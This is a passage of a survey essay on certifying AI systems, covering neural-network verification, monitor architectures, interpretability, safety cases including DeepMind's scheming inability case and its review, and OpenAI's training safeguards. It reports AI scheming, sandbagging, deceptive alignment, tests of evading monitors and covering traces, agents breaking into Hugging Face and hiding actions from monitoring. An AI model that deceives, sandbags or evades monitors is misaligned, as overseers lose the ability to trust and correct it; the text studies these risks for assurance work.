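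These results exceed the limit of a few thousand neurons that *Bounding the Black Box* gives. The first layer of VGG-16 alone has 3.2 million. Verification has also become faster. The original checks of ACAS Xu took between seconds and days, and some never finished, but three of the 2026 tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each.

But parameter count is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle a network. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundredth of the size, but they round their internal values to plus or minus one and their problems allow larger changes, and no tool proved any property of them. The proportions in the table are also not typical of ordinary images, because the people who set the transformer and CIFAR-100 problems removed images for which simple methods could already prove the property.

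How a network is trained also affects how much can be proved about it. Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easy to verify, then tried to verify them on 10,000 test images each. At a radius of 2/255 of the brightness range, the best classifier labelled 83.54 per cent of the images correctly, but the verifier could prove only 66.04 per cent both correct and robust. A wider version labelled 85.37 per cent correctly, with 60.28 per cent proved. At a radius of 8/255, accuracy fell to about 57 per cent and the proved share to about 35 per cent. An engineer who wants proofs therefore gives up some accuracy and still has no guarantee for a large share of the images.

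The verifiers are software and have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner proved 123. The problem-setters had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a verifier that reported false proofs could still score well, and ACT's score does not establish that its proofs are right. Even a sound method can give a wrong answer in close cases, because many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds.

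Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe had an AI coding assistant write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck received no penalties, but a regulator could reasonably hesitate to rely on a safety proof from a program that no person wrote. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring each verifier to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, so that only the checker, which can be much simpler, needs to be correct. This is close to the demand in aviation that the procedure behind a proof be open to inspection.

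### Rain, fog and other changes with meaning

The main objection to this work concerns which properties are verified, so better verifiers would not answer it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes the usual robustness problems as narrow and artificial. Rain, fog or something stuck on a sign can change many pixels of a real image by a large amount. The report adds that formal verification often cannot handle semantic properties, which concern what an input represents, because there is usually no formula for them. A proof of local robustness also starts from one image with a known label, so proving that a network will recognise slightly altered versions of an image of one child does not show that it will recognise another child.

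Verification researchers respond by using another network to describe realistic changes. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and tries to prove that whenever the requested distance lies in a small range, the estimated distance lies in a slightly larger one. This is much closer to what the makers of an emergency brake would want to know. The largest of these networks has 68 million parameters. Of the 21 problems in the benchmark, the winning verifier proved eight and refuted twelve.

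The reply is limited by the generator. The proof covers every picture the generator can draw in that range, but a real camera may deliver pictures it cannot draw. Checking whether the generator captures the variety of real roads requires comparing it with a sample of them.

The objection is much weaker when inputs are numbers with a known meaning. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from its sensor readings. Its engineers could write useful requirements, for example that the estimate should lie within an expected range when the readings do. Seven of the tools settled all 62 problems. For networks like these, proof can supply much of the missing design evidence.

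### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious programme aims at proofs about consequences, such as whether anyone gets hurt. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI systems as dangerous as aircraft or nuclear plants should meet standards at least as strict, and that above some level of risk the developer should have to show that they do. They do not think testing can show it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. Their model is civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while better theory later brought failures below 0.4 per cent per decade. (Better steel presumably helped.)

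A guaranteed safe system, in their definition, has a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It has to handle both risks with known odds and uncertainties that nobody can put odds on. The specification states which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation about how much risk society will bear. The verifier shows that the system will meet the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

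The guarantee can vary greatly in strength. It may be a proof that covers every input, or a sound upper bound on the probability that the system breaks its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound, provided it converges on the right value with more computation. Certifiers should treat such estimates with care, because one that will eventually be right may still be too low when the system is approved.

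The emergency brake already had a guarantee of this type, which failed on a wet road because its world model assumed too much grip. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using a conservative world model where feasible. If the model assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s², half the earlier figure, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has to start braking 55 metres from the obstacle instead of 30. The guarantee then also holds on wet roads, but the car brakes far too early on dry ones.

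Critics object that nobody can write the world model or the specification for an open environment. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are not easy to formalise in general, and their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Harel and colleagues' parking robot shows how hard that is, because its designers would have needed to think of the pet asleep under the car. For an assistant that can send messages and spend money, the relevant effects include what other people decide to do next.

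Proponents of the programme answer that engineers can define harm for one context at a time, as they do when they specify a minimum distance from pedestrians. Engineers can also use many specifications or world models at once, weighted by how plausible each is, and learn these from data. By building caution into the model, they can cover some of what they have failed to anticipate.

These answers work well for narrow tasks but less well for open ones. A world model that allowed for a pedestrian stepping out anywhere at any moment would never let the car move. A world model learned from data might be wrong, and its makers can find out only by comparing its predictions with events, so they have to test the world model instead of the AI system. This can still be an improvement, because a certifier can read a model written in terms of speed and friction and check it on a test track, and a car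 can measure in use whether its tyres still deliver the assumed deceleration. The benefit is smaller if the world model is itself a large network that nobody can read.

By 2026 the whole scheme was working for small control problems posed by other research groups. In one of the competition's benchmarks, each network contains a controller, the dynamics of the system it controls and the safety constraints. The verifier has to show that, from any state in a bounded region, the constraints hold and the system never leaves the safe set. The winner proved this for six of the twelve problems, which have between two and six state variables, and refuted it for the other six. In another benchmark, on the stability of a drone's controller, a small network stands in for the drone's physics, so the winner's 68 proofs apply only to that approximation.

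For general-purpose systems, the programme remained a research agenda. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists specification and verification among the priorities for future research. Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann and three other coordinators drew it up after a conference of more than 100 participants. Dalrymple contributed to it, and two of his co-authors, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, helped to plan it. The document also uses "verification" in the looser sense, so a persuasive argument without a proof could count.

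### A verified guard around an unverified network

Engineers can also obtain a guarantee without proving anything about the network. In a design often called a simplex architecture, a learned controller normally runs the machine while a simple monitor checks whether a simple fallback controller could still bring it to safety. The monitor hands control to the fallback before that stops being possible, so only the monitor and the fallback need proofs.

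Suppose a neural network drives the car, and the fallback is the hand-written brake. The monitor checks the gap to the obstacle every T seconds. In the worst case the network accelerates as hard as the engine allows, at b, until the next check. The car then covers vT + bT²/2 metres and reaches a speed of w = v + bT. So the monitor should leave the network in control only if the gap is at least

vT + bT²/2 + wr + w²/2a + m

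At 20 metres per second, with ten checks a second, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and the earlier braking values, this comes to about 32.8 metres. The hand-written brake alone needed 30 metres, so giving the network this freedom adds less than three metres.

The proof goes from one check to the next. If the gap passes a check, it will still be long enough at the next one for the fallback to stop the car with m metres to spare, whatever the network does in between. If the gap fails that next check, the fallback takes over at once and stops the car. The proof holds whatever the network outputs, even random numbers, so it does not require analysing the network's millions of parameters, which is difficult for verifiers.

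The engineer has proved that this car will not hit a stationary obstacle, provided that the brakes, engine and monitor's computer perform within their stated limits and the measured gap and speed are correct. The proof does not establish that the sensors will notice the obstacle. If the gap comes from a neural network that looks for obstacles in a camera image, the safety argument again depends on the unverified component. *Science of Safe AI* makes the same point about monitors in general, which suffer from "the lack of ground truth at run-time".

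The usual reply is to give the monitor a different and simpler sensor. A radar can measure the distance to an object without recognising it as a child. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate the benefit of such redundancy. If two components fail independently, each at most once in n uses, they fail together at most once in n² uses. A camera and a radar that each miss one obstacle in a thousand would then both miss the same obstacle once in a million. But their failures may not be independent. If snow covers both sensors in a tenth of the cases where the camera fails, the two together miss at least one obstacle in ten thousand, a hundred times more than the formula predicts.

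The architecture also depends on having a safe state to fall back on. A car can usually stop but an aircraft in flight cannot, and even for a car, stopping abruptly on a motorway can be dangerous. The proof does not show that the car is useful, because a monitor that never hands over control would also satisfy it.

Engineers can build similar guards for language systems for some purposes. An access rule that stops an agent from deleting database records works whatever the agent outputs, and engineers can verify the code that enforces it. They cannot write such a rule for harmful medical advice, because deciding whether advice is harmful takes another learned component. The sentence classifiers in the table are an attempt to verify such a component. Casadio and colleagues, who proposed them, suggest using verified networks as filters for larger language systems. One of their classifiers has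 to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine.

Casadio and colleagues reworded each such question in many ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those points and used the verifiers to check whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning verifier proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes, across this task and a medical one, and refuted it for the other 662. Even a successful proof covers only the small classifier, not the much larger model that turns words into numbers, and users may phrase the question in a way that lands outside every box. A refutation doesn't necessarily mean the classifier would fail in use, because the failing point may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

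Such guards make it hard to separate evidence from design and control in use. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that whether a filter is part of a system or acts on it from outside depends on where one draws the boundary. It makes sense for a certifier to count the guard as part of the system, because the proof covers the two together and no longer holds if the developer later removes the guard.

### An agent with readable knowledge

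A guard stops a machine from doing certain things but doesn't make the machine's reasons any clearer. Sifakis, who is very doubtful about evaluating neural networks, has proposed an architecture that would let people inspect an agent's reasons. At its centre is a knowledge base, a structured memory that holds the agent's goals, abilities and norms, the values it uses to weigh benefits against drawbacks, and its current model of the world and of itself.

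Three modules read and update this memory. The perception module turns camera images or text into statements about the world, for example that a traffic light 40 metres ahead is red. The reactive module predicts how the surroundings might respond to each possible action, discards the actions that the norms forbid, and chooses among the rest. The proactive module monitors the agent's own condition and sets new goals when something needs attention, such as a low battery. The design would use neural networks for perception and symbolic reasoning for much of the decision-making.

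If someone built such an agent, engineers could check the deciding part with traditional methods. They might prove that the car never enters a junction while its memory records a red light. Some of the cognitive properties would also become easier to assess. For example, an examiner could look in a chatbot's memory to see whether it had stored the fact that the Earth is round. Li and colleagues' comparison of modular and end-to-end autopilots also provides limited evidence that modular designs behave more predictably.

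A proof about the red light, however, takes the contents of the memory as given. If the perception module records a red light as green, the car can enter the junction on red and still satisfy the proved property. Sifakis wants the perception module to check new information against the agent's stored knowledge, and to raise a warning or discard the data if it does not fit. This would catch some errors but introduce others, because the module could discard a correct but implausible observation, such as a child on a motorway.

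Sifakis also acknowledges difficulties inside the architecture, which he presents as a theoretical model that does not prescribe an implementation. One unsolved problem is finding the relevant knowledge at the right moment. Search by similarity is fast, but it gives no justification for returning one item and leaving out another. Search through a graph of explicit relationships is more precise, but it needs a query from someone who already knows what matters. A proof that the agent obeys every norm it retrieves gives little assurance if the agent fails to retrieve the norm that applies.

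Sifakis illustrates the gap with language models that translate requests into database queries, which he says are generally less than 90 per cent accurate. At 90 per cent accuracy, the probability that ten queries in a row all succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. This assumes that errors are independent and uncorrected. An agent that checks its results and tries again would do better, but Sifakis wants error rates so low for critical tasks that even a large improvement would leave most of the gap.

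Planning is the other bottleneck. To predict what may happen, the reactive module has to consider each of its own actions, each response from the surroundings, and so on. With five possible actions and five possible responses at every step, ten steps produce about 95 trillion futures. Chess programs explore only a small part of such a tree, but chess has exact rules. In traffic, a partial search proves nothing about the branches it skipped. Engineers therefore again have to restrict the task until the whole tree can be searched, or add a fallback that does not depend on the plan.

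### Looking inside the network

Most deployed networks have neither a readable memory nor a proof, so some researchers try to recover design evidence from the trained network. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal representations and calculations produce its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and ask whether such understanding makes models safer.

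The methods yield different kinds of evidence. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations to see whether they contain certain information, such as whether a pedestrian is in view. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that people can interpret each one. By mid-2024 researchers had used sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. Causal tests go further, because researchers alter a feature or a connection and observe whether the behaviour changes.

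For the trained brake, a successful probe would show that the network contains information about pedestrians, but not that it uses this information to brake. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers have to be careful about what they infer from presence alone. If removing the pedestrian feature stops the car from braking for pedestrians, that is good evidence that the network relies on it. An examiner might also discover that the network responds to the stripes of a crossing and not to the person on it. Finding this before release would be very useful, because the car would have passed every test at a crossing.

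Showing that a network contains no dangerous mechanism is much harder, and a safety claim usually requires it. An examiner who has explained one mechanism that makes the car brake has not ruled out another that makes it accelerate under some rare condition. The survey also lists faults in the tools. Sparse autoencoders can produce duplicated features, and their features can change when researchers repeat the training from a different random starting point. A certifier would have trouble relying on an account of a network that depends on that starting point.

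Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures, such as training on human feedback and expert attempts to provoke bad behaviour, are not robust to failures like deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. Evidence from inside the model would be most valuable in this case. But they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic interpretability methods are suitable or sufficient for such failures, and that guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. They list false confidence among the field's risks and treat interpretability as one method among many.

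That supports a limited use of interpretability in certification. An independently reproduced causal finding about a named mechanism can explain why a system passed its tests and suggest where to test next. Probes might also reduce the number of tests a certifier needs, though that is a statistical question. A developer can then use interpretability alongside tests and partial proofs in a safety case, which has to argue explicitly for each step from the evidence to the claim that the system is acceptably safe.

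## Safety cases as partial assurance before release

A developer who cannot prove that a system is safe can still write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The evidence can include a proof about one component, track tests of another and maintenance records for a third.

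### A safety case for a slow shuttle

Suppose a neural network drives a small shuttle along a straight, fenced path at up to 5 metres per second, with the hand-written brake as a guard. The operator wants to claim that the shuttle will not hit a stationary obstacle. The guard has to take over when the gap to the obstacle falls below about 6.1 metres, given its earlier settings and the wet-road deceleration of 4 m/s². The operator can support the main claim with three smaller ones.

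| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard stops the shuttle in time if its readings are right | Proof | The computer might miss one of its ten checks a second | Analyse the worst-case running time |
| The radar detects every obstacle within 6.1 metres and overstates the distance by less than a metre | Track tests by an outside laboratory | The radar may miss a foam box | Test foam boxes, and add a second sensor if it misses them |
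| The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Braking tests on a wet surface | Every test used new tyres | Repeat the tests with worn tyres |

The argument is the reasoning that connects the smaller claims to the main one. Here, if all three smaller claims hold, the guard brakes in time whatever the network does. Each piece of evidence needs an argument too. A hundred correct radar readings on a test track support a claim about the real path only if similar objects appear on both.

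A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. Some defeaters rebut a claim by giving reason to think it false, such as a foam box that the radar misses. Others undercut the evidence but leave open whether the claim is true, such as the new tyres. The developer can respond by gathering more evidence, changing the system or narrowing the claim. For example, if a suitcase falls off a bench two metres in front of the shuttle, the shuttle will hit it even if all three smaller claims are true. The operator therefore has to limit the main claim to obstacles that were already in the path when the shuttle was at least 6.1 metres away, and deal with falling suitcases separately.

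Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built a method called Assurance 2.0 around this search for defeaters. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Minor doubts can remain if the developer assesses the risk they pose and justifies accepting it.

### DeepMind's argument from inability

By 2024, researchers were adapting safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories. The first is the argument that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) thought developers could make this argument for the systems of the time by testing them for certain dangerous abilities. For much more dangerous systems, developers would have to argue that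 their safeguards work, or that the systems will not use their abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for the internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues objectives its developer did not intend. DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", so it did not have to prove that the model's objectives were the right ones, which would have been harder.

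Let H mean that a misaligned model can cause severe harm, S that it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and A that it has basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows enough about itself and its surroundings to make use of the knowledge. The argument is then

H ⇒ (S ∧ A)
¬S ∨ ¬A
therefore ¬H

The logic is valid, and it requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities. DeepMind supported the first premise partly by comparing AI systems with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. DeepMind also cited what it described as expert consensus that situational awareness is necessary.

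The evidence for the second premise came from tests of stealth and situational awareness. There were five stealth tests. In one, the model had to spot an opportunity for subversion, take it and then alter or delete the traces. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system would miss it. Others included a long strategic task and an attempt to influence people's decisions unnoticed. Most of the eleven situational awareness tests gave the model a task on a Linux computer that it could complete only by discovering and changing some restriction. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests and generally failed the situational awareness tests. DeepMind made the evaluations public and listed many weaknesses in its own safety case.

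### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They read the case separately, modelled the system it covered, worked out how that system might cause harm, and checked each step for defeaters. One of the six, Bloomfield, helped invent Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of the method.

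The reviewers found the first premise poorly supported. A model without situational awareness could still do harm if someone put the relevant information in its prompt, and one without stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. Because either ability may be enough, the reviewers recommended changing the premise to H ⇒ (S ∨ A), which would require DeepMind to show that the model lacks both.

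The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own thresholds, one of which was a loss above $1 billion. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, well below that threshold. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample because the damage was large enough and was caused by a single change that passed the company's controls. It was an accident, but a saboteur could try to get a similar change approved. The case refutes the claim, though it does not show how much stealth a saboteur would need.

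The tests for the second premise had a coverage problem. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked, with little variation, whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tests because it was bad at using tools or gave up too soon. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests, the cover-up and the evasion of a monitor, meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Two of the others counted weakly against it. In the test of influence over people, current models swayed human decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected.

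The tests also differed from real use because they mainly examined the language model by itself, in single sessions. The reviewers modelled the deployed system as eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools, monitors and the people who assign and approve work. An assistant that cannot discover its network permissions in a test may find them in its instructions once deployed, or collect them in memory over several weeks.

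A further objection applies to any black-box test of inability. A model might recognise the test and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Doing so would require some of the awareness that the test is meant to detect. A model that hides the ability would therefore be expected to score low, just like one that lacks it. Barrett and colleagues noted that DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but gave no argument for ruling it out. They concluded that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a deployment decision with such high stakes.

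They also wanted evidence about the developer's process. Test results for one version of a model do not automatically apply to the next, so a reviewer needs to know how the company controls changes. If AI systems help write the evaluation software, someone has to check that software independently. Aviation authorities already require this kind of evidence, and a developer of neural networks can supply it even when nobody can explain the network.

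### Bias and the size of the doubt

People who build a system have reasons to find their own safety argument convincing. To correct for this, Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. In these, they challenged DeepMind's reliance on evaluations, on human oversight and on evidence about the product alone.

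The reviewers mark ten of their 20 logical defeaters as ones DeepMind had already noted, including sandbagging, noisy human baselines and the possibility that an AI system acts too fast for people to supervise. DeepMind still expected its case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The outside reviewers raised new objections and also put pressure on DeepMind to deal with the ones it had already noted.

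Looking for faults creates the opposite bias, and the Knight Capital example may be a result of it. The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or intended it as research. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review and was able to comment on a draft, but Barrett and colleagues report no reply to their criticisms. A longer exchange might have settled some of the points they raised, such as whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with roughly 185,000 employees.

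The confidence that remains is hard to quantify because it depends on judgements about what the tests measure, even when the results are the same. Suppose a model fails all eleven awareness tests, each failure is three times as likely from an unaware model as from an aware one, and a reviewer begins with even odds. If the tests are independent, the odds that the model lacks awareness become 3¹¹ to one, or 177,147 to one. If only three of the tests are distinct, the odds are 27 to one. If aware models also sometimes fail on purpose, so that each failure is only one and a half times as likely from an unaware model, the odds drop to about 3.4 to one.

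Barrett and colleagues used verbal grades instead of publishing such figures, which they considered too subjective. The evidence gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the behaviours tested, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. Two reviewers did this work and found that it helped them think about the evidence, but the output was not directly useful. Certifiers could still use the calculation above to see which assumption matters most. In this case, they would gain more from learning whether the tests are independent than from running another configuration-file test.

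### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Inability arguments soon stop being valid at companies that are trying to make their models more capable. DeepMind limited its case to immediate successors of the model within four months. Planning and awareness of context also make a product more useful, so DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on.

In 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases that depend mainly on safeguards. In July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, until it had more evidence of alignment. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*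 (2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation would have to cover three kinds of safeguard: repairing training tasks that reward cheating, isolating the model from outside systems, and monitoring what it does. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert within a set time, the affected run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. Such a safety case therefore comes while the model is still changing, before the approval of a finished product.

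OpenAI also tried to limit bias inside the company. According to Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team would look for flaws in the case, assess the risk separately and write a dissenting report, to which the training team would have to respond. Senior reviewers, including a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto the run. Research leaders would also be accountable for the runs, so one of the reviewers may have an interest in letting a run continue. The other reviewers' vetoes reduce this problem, but all the reviewers work for the same company.

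OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent gained limited internet access in September, and resumed on 1 October. By November, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. This is good evidence that the company has adopted safety cases in some form, but how rigorous they are is harder to judge from its own description.

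Safety cases remained a proposal for the wider industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's leaders wanted every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed agreed thresholds of ability. They left open who would enforce this. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a shared standards body for early 2027. He thought OpenAI's guidelines would be a very large improvement if fully implemented, but was not sure they would be enough.

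### Outside tests of inside claims

External evaluators can contribute to a safety case before anyone issues a certificate. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. That vulnerability rebuts any claim that the monitors would have seen everything the agents did. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A certifier should treat the objection as unresolved until someone outside the company has verified them.

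In November, OpenAI arranged for four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards, describing their work as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Apollo Research, would assess four claims, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
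- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Checking the first claim requires training data and records of changes to training, which are ordinary design evidence. The second claim requires tests, and the third requires records of use. An outside organisation would judge all this evidence, although Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI restricts what the assessors can see.

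The four claims also depend on one another. If monitors cannot detect the reasoning behind subversion, finding no attempts in the records of internal use is weak evidence that there were none. If Apollo found that some training tasks had rewarded models for getting past a monitor, clean results in later tests would count for less, because the same training could have taught the models to hide what they were doing. An evaluator who saw only the test results would have no reason to discount them.

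## The case for certifying systems in defined scenarios

Outside evaluators who check a developer's claims still need the developer's records. A certifier can instead test whether a system does one specified job well enough, and leave aside how it came to behave as it does. People already rely on this kind of test when examiners pass learner drivers and medical boards license surgeons without an account of what goes on in their brains.

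Medicines are an even better precedent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. Regulators approve a drug for a stated illness, dose and group of patients, mostly on evidence from trials of the drug itself, and they can narrow or withdraw the approval later. Drug approval also avoids the objection to giving an AI system the human driving test, where examiners rely on what they know about people in general, such as that they have common sense. Regulators can't rely on similar assumptions about a new drug, so the trials have to cover the intended use directly.

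The comparison has limits. Drug companies also submit chemistry, animal studies and manufacturing records, so regulators never judge a drug on trials alone. Some side effects are so rare that they appear only after millions of people have taken the drug. Still, the example shows that regulators can approve a product without an explanation of how it works, if its use is narrow and monitoring continues.

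### From a stated use to a certificate that can lapse

ChestLink, a program with European approval, writes the reports for chest X-rays it classes as normal (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025, *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*). A certifier could examine such a program as follows (the numbers are invented).

The applicant first states the use and the operational design domain. For example, the program might clear images of standing adults, taken on three named types of machine, in hospitals where a radiologist reads every image it does not clear. The applicant and the certifier then set thresholds according to the harm each kind of error would do. A missed tumour can kill the patient, while an unnecessary referral takes a radiologist a few minutes. They might therefore allow the program to miss disease in at most one in 1,000 diseased patients, but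 to refer up to half of all healthy ones.

Next, the certifier needs test images. A random sample from the hospitals' daily work shows how often the program fails in ordinary use. A constructed test, such as a set of images with a small tumour hidden behind the heart, shows how well the program performs on a case that a random sample would seldom include. The certifier should report the two results separately, because the failure rate on deliberately difficult images does not measure how often the program fails in ordinary use.

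An evaluator independent of the developer runs the tests on the exact version hospitals will buy. If the program passes, the certifier issues a certificate that lists the version, the use, the conditions, the thresholds and an expiry date. The expiry date matters even if the program never changes, because hospitals buy new machines and their patients change.

A doctor will notice when the program refers a healthy patient, but nobody looks again at the images it clears. To monitor for missed cases, the hospital must therefore have radiologists reread a random sample of those images. When the certificate expires, or earlier if the rereading turns up too many misses, the certifier can renew it, restrict it to fewer machines or patients, or revoke it.

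### Random samples from a described domain

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) use "functional trustworthiness" for the aspects of trustworthiness that depend directly on what the system has learned to do. For a test of it to be meaningful, they require a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on a risk analysis, and independent random samples from that domain.

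No formula gives the probability of every possible X-ray. Nessler and colleagues therefore ask for a description in words of how someone could collect one random case at a time, which they call the technical distribution. Outside engineers who know the field should all understand the description the same way. For a medical system, it would include the X-ray machine's specification, instructions for positioning patients, and the patients' ethnicity.

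If the system only gives advice, the description should also include the intended user. The maker of a car's navigation system can assume an experienced driver who will notice that a suggested road is closed. The maker of a program that identifies mushrooms has to expect users who know nothing about mushrooms and will eat what it labels safe.

Under the performance requirements, engineers decide what likelihood of a fault they can accept, then test whether the model achieves it. In ordinary risk management, they usually treat the likelihood of a fault as a given.

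Random sampling reduces one problem with coverage, because testers no longer have to assume that a system that passes a hard case will pass an easy one. Easy cases appear in the sample as often as they do in use. Apollo, the autopilot that pulled out and crashed only when it had more room ahead, would eventually meet such a merge in a random sample of merges. But this may take a long time, and very rare failures require very large samples.

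An average can also hide a bad result for a small group. A program that fails on 20 per cent of the images from one type of patient, and on none of the others, has an overall failure rate of only 1 per cent if that type makes up a twentieth of all patients. The certifier therefore needs a threshold for each group that matters. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more cases from critical groups, provided that they correct for it afterwards. If group i makes up a share wᵢ of real use and the system fails on a share pᵢ of its cases, the failure rate in use is

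p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Suppose bedside images make up 10 per cent of use but half of the test sample. If the program fails on 4 per cent of bedside images and 0.5 per cent of other images, it fails on 2.25 per cent of the sample, but its failure rate in use is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85 per cent.

Nessler and colleagues' strictest condition is that no information about the test cases may reach the training process, even through what the engineers remember. They therefore reject fixed test sets for certification, because a company with money at stake will sooner or later learn something about a set that the certifier reuses. The certifier has to draw new cases after training ends. For the X-ray program, this means collecting new images, and radiologists' opinions on each, at every renewal.

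They have little interest in how developers choose training data. In their view, requiring "representative" training data does not make a model fair, because some examples affect the result far more than others, and only a test of the finished model can show whether it is fair. They write that a professionally developed system differs from a careless one "exclusively" in how precisely its makers defined the domain and whether they tested the system statistically in that domain.

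If a developer's records show that training rewarded a model for getting past a monitor, a certifier should trust the model's clean test results less. Nessler and colleagues accept that random sampling doesn't measure resistance to attackers. They also consider differences between a model's training data and the data it receives in use an unsolved problem for certification.

Their method suits what they call locked systems, which stay the same after assessment. An update can make a model better or worse, and only another test shows which. They think a certifier can measure a chatbot's answers to typical first questions, because people's usual questions can be sampled just as X-rays can. But after the first answer, users often rephrase until they get what they want, which means they are searching the model for a particular output, as an attacker would. A certificate limited to first questions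 would leave out most of what people do with a chatbot in 2026. For an agent, sampling whole tasks would make more sense, because each action changes the agent's next input.

### Paperwork and false assurance

Nessler and colleagues attacked the European Union's draft AI Act of 2023 and the technical standards planned to accompany it. They objected that the draft required a huge volume of documentation but set no testable level of quality. They argued that assessing systems this way creates an illusion of trust and is "at best naive and at worst grossly negligent". One of the colleagues, Doms, works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells a certificate that covers the quality of the finished product, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. The argument also concerns the draft, and does not show that the law as passed has the same fault.

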